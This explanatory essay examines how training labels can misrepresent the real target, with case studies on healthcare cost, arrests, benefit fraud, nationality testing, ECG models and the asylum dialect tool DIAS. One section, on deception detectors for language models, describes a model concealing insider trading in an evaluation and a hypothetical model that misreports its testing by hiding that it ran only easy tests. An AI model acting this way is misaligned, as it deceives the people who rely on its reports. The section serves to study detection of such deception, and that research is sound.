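Input data can make an unfair label more harmful. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets on subjects such as income, employment and chest X-rays. In one experiment they removed examples of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in another they changed some of that group's training labels from positive to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

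Ceccon and colleagues then measured how much the share of real positives a model found differed between the groups. Changing the disadvantaged group's labels often had a large effect on this gap, especially when the inputs revealed which group a person belonged to, while removing the group from training altogether usually had little effect. They call such inputs "proxies" and measure their strength with a score called AUC, where 0.5 means the inputs are no better than chance at identifying a person's group and 1 means they separate the groups perfectly.

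| Dataset and disadvantaged group | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of positives changed | Gap with all positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A model can learn a harsher rule for one group, and so closely reproduce the unfair labels, only if its inputs reveal who belongs to that group. In the employment data, a model without that information also found fewer of the advantaged group's real positives, which kept the gap between the groups small.

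Adding more examples of a disadvantaged group may not help if their labels are unfair. With 20% of the positive labels changed, leaving the group out of training entirely produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs, so they are a weak argument for excluding any group, but a better one for checking a group's labels before collecting more of them.

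None of these datasets contained speech, and the researchers changed the labels artificially. But a program trained on officers' past decisions about nationality could have a similar problem. If officers had often wrongly recorded Syrians from near the Iraqi border as Iraqi, the program could learn to associate their accent with that label and repeat the mistake, while staying accurate for people from Damascus.

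Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the most revealing inputs reduced the effect of unfair labels. A developer can do this with tabular data by deleting a column, but a program that recognises dialects from speech needs the same accent that reveals where someone grew up.

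## Where else have models predicted the wrong outcome, and how was it discovered?

Outside asylum, people have also relied on labels that did not record what they wanted to know. The best-known example comes from American healthcare, where researchers could compare a commercial model's scores with both its label and a separate record of patients' health.

### Health costs and health needs

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to know who needs the help most. They buy software that ranks patients by risk, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

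*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the cost of the patient's care the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice because sick people usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

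Cost is a poor measure of need when equally sick people receive different amounts of care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than for those with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

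Companies rarely let outsiders examine such a tool, but these researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used it. They had the scores, inputs, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. This let them compare Black and White patients with the same risk score:

| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
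| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The third row shows that Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. A developer who checked the tool only against its label would have seen just the first two rows and concluded that the tool treated both groups alike.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who receive less care probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the true gap may be larger. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings supported the finding by showing that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

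The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthier White patients just above that threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

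### What happened when the label changed

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated most at risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
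| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but all three identified patients who were both expensive and sick. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group almost doubled when chronic conditions replaced total cost as the label. A developer comparing only overall performance might have missed this and concluded that the choice of label hardly mattered.

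Doctors did little to correct the original tool's errors. The hospital referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who saw further information and could suggest enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. This is a reason for caution about BAMF's argument that officers weigh DIAS reports with other information, although doctors and asylum officers make very different decisions.

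The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

Even a good measure of health need may not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Some of the neediest patients may have illnesses that extra appointments cannot improve, although health systems assume that these patients benefit most. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that enrolment can improve a patient's health while raising the cost of care, so patients helped by the programme could look worse by the cost label.

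### What has changed since 2019

On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue containing the study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the tool, Impact Pro. According to Government Technology, the regulators demanded that the company either show the tool was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the researchers had objected that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

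The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) now requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. This would presumably cover the 2019 tool, which used age and sex, but might not cover a tool that predicted cost from diagnoses and past bills alone, even if it had the same fault.

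Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. But the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that changed priorities and a reorganisation of the health department had made enforcement less clear. The rules also ban discrimination through these tools more generally, so using a harmful label could still break them.

California has developed a system that does not use cost as its label. The Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes ten models, five for adults and five for children, that cover people in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The models predict harmful physical and behavioural health events, underuse of physical and behavioural healthcare, and social problems such as unstable housing. Each person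 receives the highest risk level that any relevant model assigns.

The underuse models address the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Someone who rarely sees a doctor costs little, so a model that predicts cost can rate them as healthy. In California's system, predicted underuse became one of the main reasons for rating an adult as high risk. As of July 2025, the state had not yet decided on formal adoption.

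The new labels also have limits, because they come entirely from insurance claims and eligibility records. The underuse models are built to find people who miss recommended care despite a known health risk, so a person with an undiagnosed illness may still look healthy. The department checked the models' performance by race, language and sex, but against the same recorded outcomes, so these checks could easily miss illness that was never recorded.

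Researchers also use the cost example to try out new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study of healthcare datasets, tested whether a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to detect the biased label and choose a better one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined how the choice of inputs affects the same problem.

### Arrests and offences

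Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to release. They want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but the tools generally learn from records of new arrests. New arrests differ from new crimes because many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the chance of arrest varies.

Suppose that in each of two towns, 40 of every 100 people released commit another crime. Police arrest half of these offenders in one town and a quarter in the other. A model could correctly predict arrest rates of 20% and 10%, and a judge would wrongly conclude that people in the first town were twice as likely to reoffend.

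Some developers preferred arrests for violent crime, which they thought reflected offending more accurately. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records of violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. These records include incidents without an arrest and often describe the offender's race, so the researchers could compare how often police arrested Black and White offenders.

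Researchers found racial differences in the likelihood of arrest, but the size and direction of those differences depended on the type of crime and its circumstances. Arrest rates also varied widely between places. A developer therefore could not fix the label by adjusting every Black defendant's risk score by the same amount.

The incident records are incomplete because they contain only crimes that police knew about. If victims in some groups or places report crimes less often, the comparison will miss part of the problem. Arrest is therefore harder to replace as a label than health cost, because the hospital already had records of chronic conditions, while no court has a list of everyone who committed another crime.

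Coston cites the study as a reason to question whether arrest is equally valid for different racial groups. She also applied her own test of discriminant validity to criminal justice data, mainly to show its limitations.

### Incorrect claims and fraudulent claims

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which a claim form does not record. According to Coston, the department used a label that showed whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. If one man hid a second job and one woman misunderstood a question about her savings, their claims would have the same label.

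A model trained on this label could learn to recognise people who find the forms difficult or whose circumstances are complicated. It might flag them as possible fraudsters because they are likely to make honest mistakes. Each honest mistake it flagged would count as a correct prediction in its accuracy score.

Coston writes that investigations later found the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by disability and age. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the department's own fairness analysis had found such disparities in a system for checking requests for advance payments. Campaigners had obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The department defended the system by saying that a human still made the final decision.

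The disparities are a good reason to investigate, but they do not show how often the model confused mistakes with fraud. A model could have unequal error rates even with a valid label. The objection to this label comes from the definition of fraud, and people could have raised it before anyone trained a model.

The department could test whether the model ranked suspected fraud above honest mistakes by comparing the model's scores with the department's existing reviews of random samples of benefit claims. Those reviews estimate fraud and claimant error separately for national statistics, although they also rely on someone's judgement about intent.

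The label's validity also depends on how the department uses it. If officials only want to correct payments, inaccuracy is a sensible label, because an overpayment costs the state the same amount whether the claimant lied or misread a form. It becomes a poor label when they treat a high score as a reason to suspect dishonesty or suspend someone's payments.

### Ancestry, isotopes and nationality

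In 2009 the UK Border Agency tried a biological approach to the question that DIAS now helps officers answer. Its Human Provenance pilot project tested people who claimed asylum as Somalis but whom officials suspected of coming from elsewhere, such as Kenya. To determine their nationality, the agency planned to compare their DNA with that of different populations and measure isotopes in their hair and nails. Isotopes are forms of the same element with different masses, and their proportions in the body partly reflect local food and water.

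DNA contains information about a person's ancestors, but nationality depends on law. Ethnic Somalis also live in Kenya and Ethiopia, where many are citizens, so even a perfect test for Somali ancestry could not establish Somali nationality. Hair and nails grow continuously, so the isotopes in a sample mostly reflect where someone has lived in recent months. If an applicant had spent a year in Britain, the isotopes might provide little evidence of whether they had lived in Somalia before.

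Scientists objected as soon as the journal *Science* reported on the plan. Alec Jeffreys, who invented DNA fingerprinting, said that nobody had done the research needed to tell these African populations apart. He added that assigning someone to a population would not establish nationality, because "people move!" This second objection would apply even if the test never made a mistake.

The agency later abandoned the project. The critics could show that the reasoning was unsound without testing Somalis and Kenyans with known passports. Such a test could have shown how often ancestry and nationality differed among the people officials suspected, but it could not have made ancestry a legal basis for nationality.

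### A heart diagnosis recorded only for tested patients

A label can also mislead when it is missing for most of the people a model will assess. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied this problem in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, using the diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can help emergency doctors identify the condition, but they need an invasive examination called angiography to see the arteries properly.

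The researchers trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone this examination. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Untested patients have no label, and doctors do not select patients for testing at random. Some forms of the syndrome can also occur with a normal ECG, so doctors must diagnose them from symptoms, blood tests or other information that the models do not receive.

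Together, these facts can make a normal ECG look dangerous. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 100 of them have a form of the disease that an ECG cannot show. Because doctors recognise other warning signs, they test 80 of those 100, but only 90 of the 900 healthy patients.

Suppose also that 40% of patients with abnormal ECGs have the disease, and that doctors test 90% of them whether or not they have it.

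| | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 40% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that those with normal ECGs had the higher risk. If a hospital used that model on the untested patients, the model would rank them in reverse order of risk.

Schubert and colleagues express the mechanism with Bayes' rule. For patients with a given ECG, let π be the share who have the undetectable disease. Let a be the probability that doctors test someone who has it, and b the probability that they test someone who does not. The odds of having the disease are then

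among tested patients: π/(1 − π) × a/b

among untested patients: π/(1 − π) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

If a is larger than b, testing concentrates disease in the tested group and leaves less of it in the untested group. The effect is strongest for ECGs that would rarely lead to a test on their own. In the researchers' simulations, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and the label included undetectable cases. With the most selective testing, it reversed once undetectable cases made up about 35 to 40% of all cases.

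To look for this in real patients, the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days, including deaths, because hospitals also record these for untested people. Their American data covered 2,437 emergency visits followed by the invasive examination and 65,854 followed by neither that examination nor a stress test. They measured performance by AUC, where a score below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards.

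The three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 at predicting stents or surgery among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting cardiac events among untested patients. A hospital that evaluated them only on tested patients would have thought they worked well.

Schubert and colleagues also trained models on separate forms of the disease, using ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography. They then applied these models to the untested American patients:

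| Label used for training | AUC for cardiac events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |

Among the tenth of patients whom the unstable angina model rated safest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk. The broad label mixed useful and misleading patterns, which largely cancelled each other out.

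The results fit the proposed mechanism well. The one slight surprise is that the model trained on heart attacks without the characteristic pattern still ranked patients fairly well, even though these heart attacks can also leave the ECG normal.

The researchers acknowledge that cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for a missed diagnosis. Some patients may have gone untested because they were too frail for an invasive examination or were dying of something else. Their abnormal ECGs and early deaths could explain part of the reversal. The results were similar for deaths alone and mostly similar for events with blood test evidence of heart damage, but neither result rules out this explanation.

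The study appeared in 2026, so it is too early to know whether hospitals or developers will change their practice. The researchers recommend choosing labels that a model can detect from its inputs and checking its performance on people whom doctors did not test.

### False statements, lying on instruction and deception

Developers want to know when a language model is trying to deceive them, so some researchers have built detectors that examine the numbers the model computes while it produces an answer. These detectors are often linear probes, a simple kind of classifier. A probe's training examples need labels, but nobody has a direct record of a model's intent.

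Lie detectors are often trained on statements labeled true or false, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. These labels don't show whether a model is being deceptive. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may have learned the wrong answer rather than lied. A model can also deceive with a true statement, for example by reporting that its code passed every test it ran but leaving out that it ran only the easy ones. A detector trained on truth labels could match the label in both cases and still be wrong about whether the model was deceiving anyone.

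Researchers can also instruct a model to lie in some examples and answer honestly in others, then label each example by the instruction given. This keeps many innocent mistakes from being labelled as lies, but a model that lies on request is following instructions. A detector might learn to recognise the instruction or role-playing, and miss a model that deceives its user without being told to.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) examined how far such training carries over. The researchers trained probes on contrasting instructions and simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic situations, including one in which a model concealed insider trading. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, which makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only the wording of the instructions. However, the scores depend on which test responses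 the researchers decided to count as deceptive.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such a detector, because they can rarely be confident that a response is deceptive or honest. A model that conceals a trade might be protecting itself or continuing a story in which traders usually conceal such things, and its words could be the same in both cases. Smith et al. consider the proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

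*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, and the lies vary in both reason and subject. The three detection methods tested consistently missed certain kinds of lies, especially those a reader could not identify from the conversation alone. This is good evidence that a detector's score on one type of lie may not apply to another. But the benchmark defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so it leaves out deception that uses true statements.

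### Second measurements and arguments

People discovered these problems in different ways:

| Label and question | Main evidence of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Health cost for health need | A second measure: chronic conditions and laboratory results |
| Arrest for offending | A second measure: violent incidents with and without an arrest |
| Incorrect claim for fraud | Argument from the definition of fraud |
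| Ancestry and isotopes for nationality | Argument from law, genetics and migration |
| Treatment after testing for heart disease | A second measure: cardiac events in untested patients |
| False or instructed statements for deception | Mostly argument, with some tests on other kinds of lies |

Suspicious results can also reveal a problem before anyone has a second measure. Coston gives the example of an Amazon recruiting algorithm that penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's Medical School in London stopped using an admissions algorithm that screened out women and ethnic minorities, a pattern it had learned from earlier decisions. Both institutions wanted to find people who would do well, but their data recorded whom earlier selectors had preferred.

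Critics discredited the Human Provenance project by argument alone, because ancestry has so little to do with the legal definition of nationality. Health cost was harder to dismiss as a proxy for illness, because it does rise with illness. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, yet cost remained the usual label. The 2019 study measured how much this disparity affected a tool that hospitals were using, and the manufacturer could repeat the measurement on its own data.

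A second measure can also be flawed. Data on chronic conditions depend on diagnosis, incident records depend on reports to the police, and cardiac events can have other causes. When two measures disagree, someone therefore has to explain why one is closer to the real question. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this convincingly because blood tests and diagnoses supported the same conclusion.

The objections to using dialect as evidence of nationality still rest mainly on argument and individual cases. The Dutch amnesty made it possible to check a few human analysts' reports against a second measure, but BAMF has published no comparable check of DIAS.

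## Which tests can reveal an invalid proxy?

The easiest test to run is a thought experiment that Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) call the oracle test in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. The tester imagines an oracle that predicts the label perfectly for everyone, then considers which concerns about the model remain. A more accurate model could address only the concerns that disappear.

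The researchers were working on a tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20 for how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years if it investigates. Four concerns would remain even if these predictions were perfect:

- Removal is a stand-in for severe abuse or neglect, and may match it better for some racial groups than for others.
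- The agency has to consider more than removal, such as which services a family needs.
- The oracle doesn't explain why a child will be removed.
- It doesn't say whether help for the family could prevent the removal.

The same test works for DIAS. With a perfect dialect oracle, an officer would learn that the Hazara man from Quetta speaks Dari but still not know his citizenship. Anyone could have noticed this before BAMF collected any recordings. But the oracle test only finds problems that somebody thinks of, and it can't show how often the label and the real target disagree, which takes data to measure.

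### Checking against other records

An agency that records several outcomes related to the real target can use outcome cross-validation, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as training a model on one proxy and testing it on others that experts consider reasonable. For example, a child welfare agency might test a model trained on foster care placements against confirmed abuse and hospital stays. The comparison of health costs with chronic conditions was a test of this kind.

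Good results on all the proxies are weaker evidence if the proxies share a fault. Arrests and convictions, for example, both depend on where the police patrol. If BAMF checked DIAS against the nationalities its officers had accepted, the two might agree partly because the officers had read the DIAS reports.

An audit on people whose true Y\* is known avoids this problem. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes one based on an American health survey that tested all its participants' blood for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. The researchers trained a model on the doctors' diagnoses alone and compared its predictions with a label that included the blood tests. The model underestimated the risk for every racial group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The audit worked because the survey also tested people who rarely see a doctor.

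An audit can mislead if the people in it are unusual. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe how Meta tried to measure the number of scam accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but most came from a queue of suspicious ones. Scams made up 31.9% of the reviewed accounts and an estimated 3.0% of the whole platform after the researchers reweighted the sample. (Meta altered its published figures slightly for confidentiality.)

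Meta wanted to replace the experts with one of three cheaper methods. One agreed well with the experts on the reviewed accounts, but after reweighting, the three caught only 17% to 32% of scams. The weights were so uneven that even these figures were unreliable, and Meta rejected all three methods.

Many researchers never compare their label with the real target. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) surveyed AI papers to check whether they made this comparison. One paper called its quality signal "a weak surrogate for true answer quality" but did not measure how weak.

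Known-group comparisons need less information than an audit, because researchers only have to find groups that should differ on Y\*. They can also look for differences where there should be none. Coston compares this to giving some patients a placebo. If they improve as much as the patients who took the drug, the drug probably isn't responsible. Developers of a dialect program could run it on the few seconds of line noise before each applicant speaks. If it still named the right dialect more often than chance, it would be recognising telephones or offices. Such comparisons can expose a bad measure, but they don't give an error rate for individuals, and two groups may differ for reasons nobody considered.

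### How wrong would the label have to be?

When nobody can observe Y\*, researchers can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how far the label would have to depart from Y\* to overturn a conclusion. This requires only the existing predictions and labels, plus assumptions about what kinds of mistakes the label contains.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this test to COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and more often rated white defendants who went on to reoffend as low risk. Some people attributed these gaps entirely to the higher reoffending rate recorded among Black defendants.

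The researchers supposed that some white defendants had committed new crimes without being caught. For simplicity, they also assumed that police made no false arrests and caught every Black reoffender. If the uncaught reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, both groups would have reoffended at the same rate. For most ways of dividing these uncaught reoffenders between high and low scores, the gaps in error rates grew.

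A tool's miss rate for rearrest can differ from its miss rate for reoffending. Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 defendants, and the tool had rated 20 of those 40 as low risk, so it missed 50%. If another 10 defendants reoffended without being caught, the tool missed between 20 and 30 of the 50 who reoffended, or 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the 10 it had rated as low risk.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated such calculations and applied them to 14 datasets often used in fairness research. One model met a common fairness standard on income data, but if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true gap between groups could have been as large as mathematically possible. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller. Extra assumptions narrow the range, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that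 unrealistic ones create a false sense of security, and they recommend starting with as few as possible.

DIAS's accuracy on nationality is at least a + b − 1 (the earlier lower bound), where a is its accuracy on dialect and b is the share of people whose dialect gives the right answer about their nationality. With a at 87%, b must be at least 93% to guarantee 80% accuracy on nationality. If b is 80%, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 67%.

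### Coston's falsification test

Coston's 2026 test for discriminant validity doesn't require Y\* either. It checks whether a score predicts outcomes it should predict better than one it shouldn't. The tester first names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for Y\*, and an impermissible outcome, such as race or a different illness. Every outcome must be yes-or-no and recorded for the same people.

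With one permissible outcome, the test has four steps:

1. Set some people aside for calibration. Use them to fit one curve that turns the score into a probability of the permissible outcome, and a separate curve for the impermissible outcome. Each curve has the form 1/(1 + exp(A × score + B)), with its own A and B.
2. For everyone else, calculate how badly the score predicted each outcome. A common measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.
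3. Subtract each person's loss for the permissible outcome from their loss for the impermissible one. A positive difference Δ means the score predicted the permissible outcome better for that person.
4. Apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then put the signs back and add up the ranks: W = Σ sign(Δᵢ) × rank(|Δᵢ|).

For example, differences of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 have ranks 3, 2 and 1, so W is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The score passes if a W at least as large as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time for a score that predicted both outcomes equally well.

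The separate calibration matters because some outcomes can be much more common than others. A model trained on an outcome that half of people have will mostly give probabilities near 50%. Those probabilities would look like poor predictions of a trait that 93% of people have, even if the score separated people with and without the trait almost perfectly.

When there are several permissible outcomes, the tester ranks the losses for each person, with rank 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across people. If the score predicted all outcomes equally well, this average would be about (M + 2)/2, where M is the number of permissible outcomes, or 2.5 when M = 3.

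A computer then shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes and recalculates the average, B times in all. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with an average at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

and the score passes if this is low enough. Someone who tests several models or impermissible outcomes has more chances of a lucky pass, so Coston uses Holm's correction. With two tests, the lower p-value must be at most 2.5%, and only if it passes does the other have to be at most 5%.

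A score that fails the test may still be valid. The test limits how often invalid scores pass, but not how often valid ones fail, which can easily happen in a small sample. A failure therefore doesn't by itself show that a score is probably invalid. When a score fails, Coston recommends collecting more data first, and warns developers against adjusting the model until it passes.

### Law students and defendants

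Coston tried the test on a model that predicts whether law students will get above-median first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass for race either.

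The test seems to depend more on base rates than Coston intended. In these data, 93% of students are recorded as white, so a score containing no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25. For first-year grades, which split students in half, its loss would be 0.69. Race would appear easier to predict than grades, by 0.44, although the score contains no information about either.

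One of Coston's additional tests shows the same problem. The model barely distinguished students in the highest income category from the rest (AUC 0.54), yet after calibration its loss on income was lower than its loss on grades for 92% of students. About 92% of students were outside that category, so the model could achieve a low loss on them by giving every student a low probability of being in it.

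The main conclusion about race probably holds. The measured gap between first-year grades and race was 0.50, slightly more than base rates alone would produce. The AUC, which does not depend on base rates, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. But the evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker, since its AUC was 0.64 for race and 0.65 for passing the bar. The test would be fairer if it compared each loss with the loss from always guessing the base rate.

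Coston also tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The scores did not pass for age, with a p-value of nearly 1. Only about a third of even the highest-scoring defendants were under 25, so base rates may again explain part of the result. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the corrected threshold of 0.025. If Coston had tested only race, the threshold would have been 0.05 and the scores would have passed.

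Even if COMPAS had clearly passed, the test would have shown only that it predicts arrests better than it predicts age or race. It might still predict arrests better than it predicts crimes. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use such scores to decide whom to release. No version of the test can detect an impermissible outcome that nobody included.

### A test for a dialect tool

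A useful test of DIAS would include many people whose dialect suggests the wrong country. To test how it handles claims to be Syrian, BAMF could recruit 200 people for each of four groups:

| | Grew up where people speak Levantine Arabic | Grew up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian nationals | Syrians from Damascus | Syrians from near the Iraqi border or raised in Egypt |
| Other nationals | Lebanese from Beirut, Egyptians raised in Damascus | Egyptians from Cairo |

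The testers would need evidence of nationality that does not depend on speech, such as authenticated passports or confirmation from the state concerned. School records and relatives could help establish where each person grew up. Before the test, BAMF would also have to write down which DIAS results it considers inconsistent with being Syrian.

The speakers would describe the usual picture over an office telephone, and neither they nor their relatives should appear in the training data. In their first evaluation, Allegheny County's developers allowed siblings from the same report to be split between the training and test data, which made the tool look more accurate than it was.

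Native speakers would then label the dialect in each recording without knowing the speaker's history or the DIAS result. Other staff would compare each DIAS report with a claim to be Syrian, without knowing which speakers are Syrian. Some of the non-Syrians should try to sound Syrian, because real applicants who lie about their origin might do so.

This would give three separate error rates:

| Error rate | What counts as an error |
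|---|---|
| Dialect | DIAS names a different dialect from the one the listeners hear |
| Socialisation | The DIAS label does not fit the place where the speaker grew up |
| Nationality | The report contradicts a Syrian's claim or supports a non-Syrian's |

BAMF should publish these for each group and report the two kinds of nationality error separately, because refusing a genuine Syrian has very different consequences from believing a false claimant.

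Oversampling people with unexpected dialects gives a more precise estimate of the classifier's error rate for them. In the earlier example, one in five Syrians did not speak Levantine Arabic. A random sample of 400 Syrians would include about 80 such people, which gives a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points. Including 200 of them would reduce that maximum to 7 points.

The overall rate then needs to be weighted by each group's real share of applicants. In that example, reports contradicted 13% of Syrians who spoke Levantine and 96% of those who didn't. The overall rate would be 54.5% if the two groups were the same size, but 29.6% if 80% of applicants spoke Levantine. BAMF could estimate these shares by asking applicants at their interviews where they have lived.

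The four equal groups would also suit Coston's test. Syrian nationality would be the permissible outcome and a Levantine-speaking upbringing the impermissible one. Each would apply to half of the speakers, so base rates could not distort the comparison. DIAS would probably fail, since it was built to recognise dialects.

BAMF could find out how the reports affect decisions by having officers record their opinion before and after reading one. Allegheny County's call screeners already rate each case before they see the tool's score. Their supervisors overrode almost a quarter of the investigations the tool had marked as mandatory, so the tool's error rate was not the same as the county's.

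### What applicants with documents can show

BAMF could start with applicants who hand in a passport after their DIAS test. This would require no new recordings. Staff do not normally use DIAS on applicants who arrive with valid passports, but BAMF could also ask them to volunteer for a test.

Applicants with passports probably differ from those who never produce documents. Applicants without documents may more often belong to minorities or displaced families and speak an unexpected dialect. If so, the error rate measured on people with passports would underestimate the error rate for everyone else.

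The DIAS report can also influence who produces a passport. A genuine Syrian whose claim it contradicts has a strong reason to ask relatives to send his passport, while a Jordanian pretending to be Syrian has a strong reason to hide his. This would make wrong contradictions look more common than they are. Passports that arrive later could therefore show how often DIAS contradicts honest people, but reveal little about how often it detects false claims.

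Reweighting could correct for recorded differences, such as age or home region. It would not help if people with passports differed in ways BAMF had not recorded, or if hardly anyone from a particular border region had a passport. Meta had a similar problem with its suspicious accounts.

A sensitivity analysis could show how much this matters. Suppose 40% of the genuine Syrians tested eventually produce a passport, and DIAS had contradicted 15% of them. With no assumptions about the rest, the contradiction rate for all genuine Syrians could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. If the rate for those without passports is at most 30%, twice the rate for those with them, the maximum falls to 24%. The recruited speakers from border regions could help BAMF judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

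### Why persecution risk has no such sample

A passport can confirm someone's nationality whether or not they receive protection, but no document can confirm their risk of persecution, because nobody can observe what would have happened to protected refugees at home (the selective labels problem described earlier).

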